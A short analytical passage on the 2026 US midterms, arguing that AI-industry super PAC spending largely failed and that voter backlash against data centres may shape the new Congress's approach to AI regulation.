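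White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million. Their candidates won safe races, but most of the money they spent in competitive races went to losers. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, the AI groups' largest general election bet lost in that state, and so did most of the Republicans they backed. Public First, a rival group, called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

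Public First had an interest in saying so. Democrats won control of Congress, and many Republicans would have lost that year no matter who paid for their advertisements. The results suggest that a politician can support AI regulation and survive a well-funded attack, which should reassure advocates who feared that the industry would defeat them. They are weaker evidence about partisanship. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found a backlash against AI in both parties, but the issue could still divide along party lines if the industry's money comes to be associated with defeated Republicans.

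Most voters were not thinking about superintelligence either. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped decide important races. This is close to the popular movement against AI, with its own demands, that Leicht had predicted. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate AI than the last one, but it could easily begin with rules on where companies may build data centres and leave the most powerful models unregulated.
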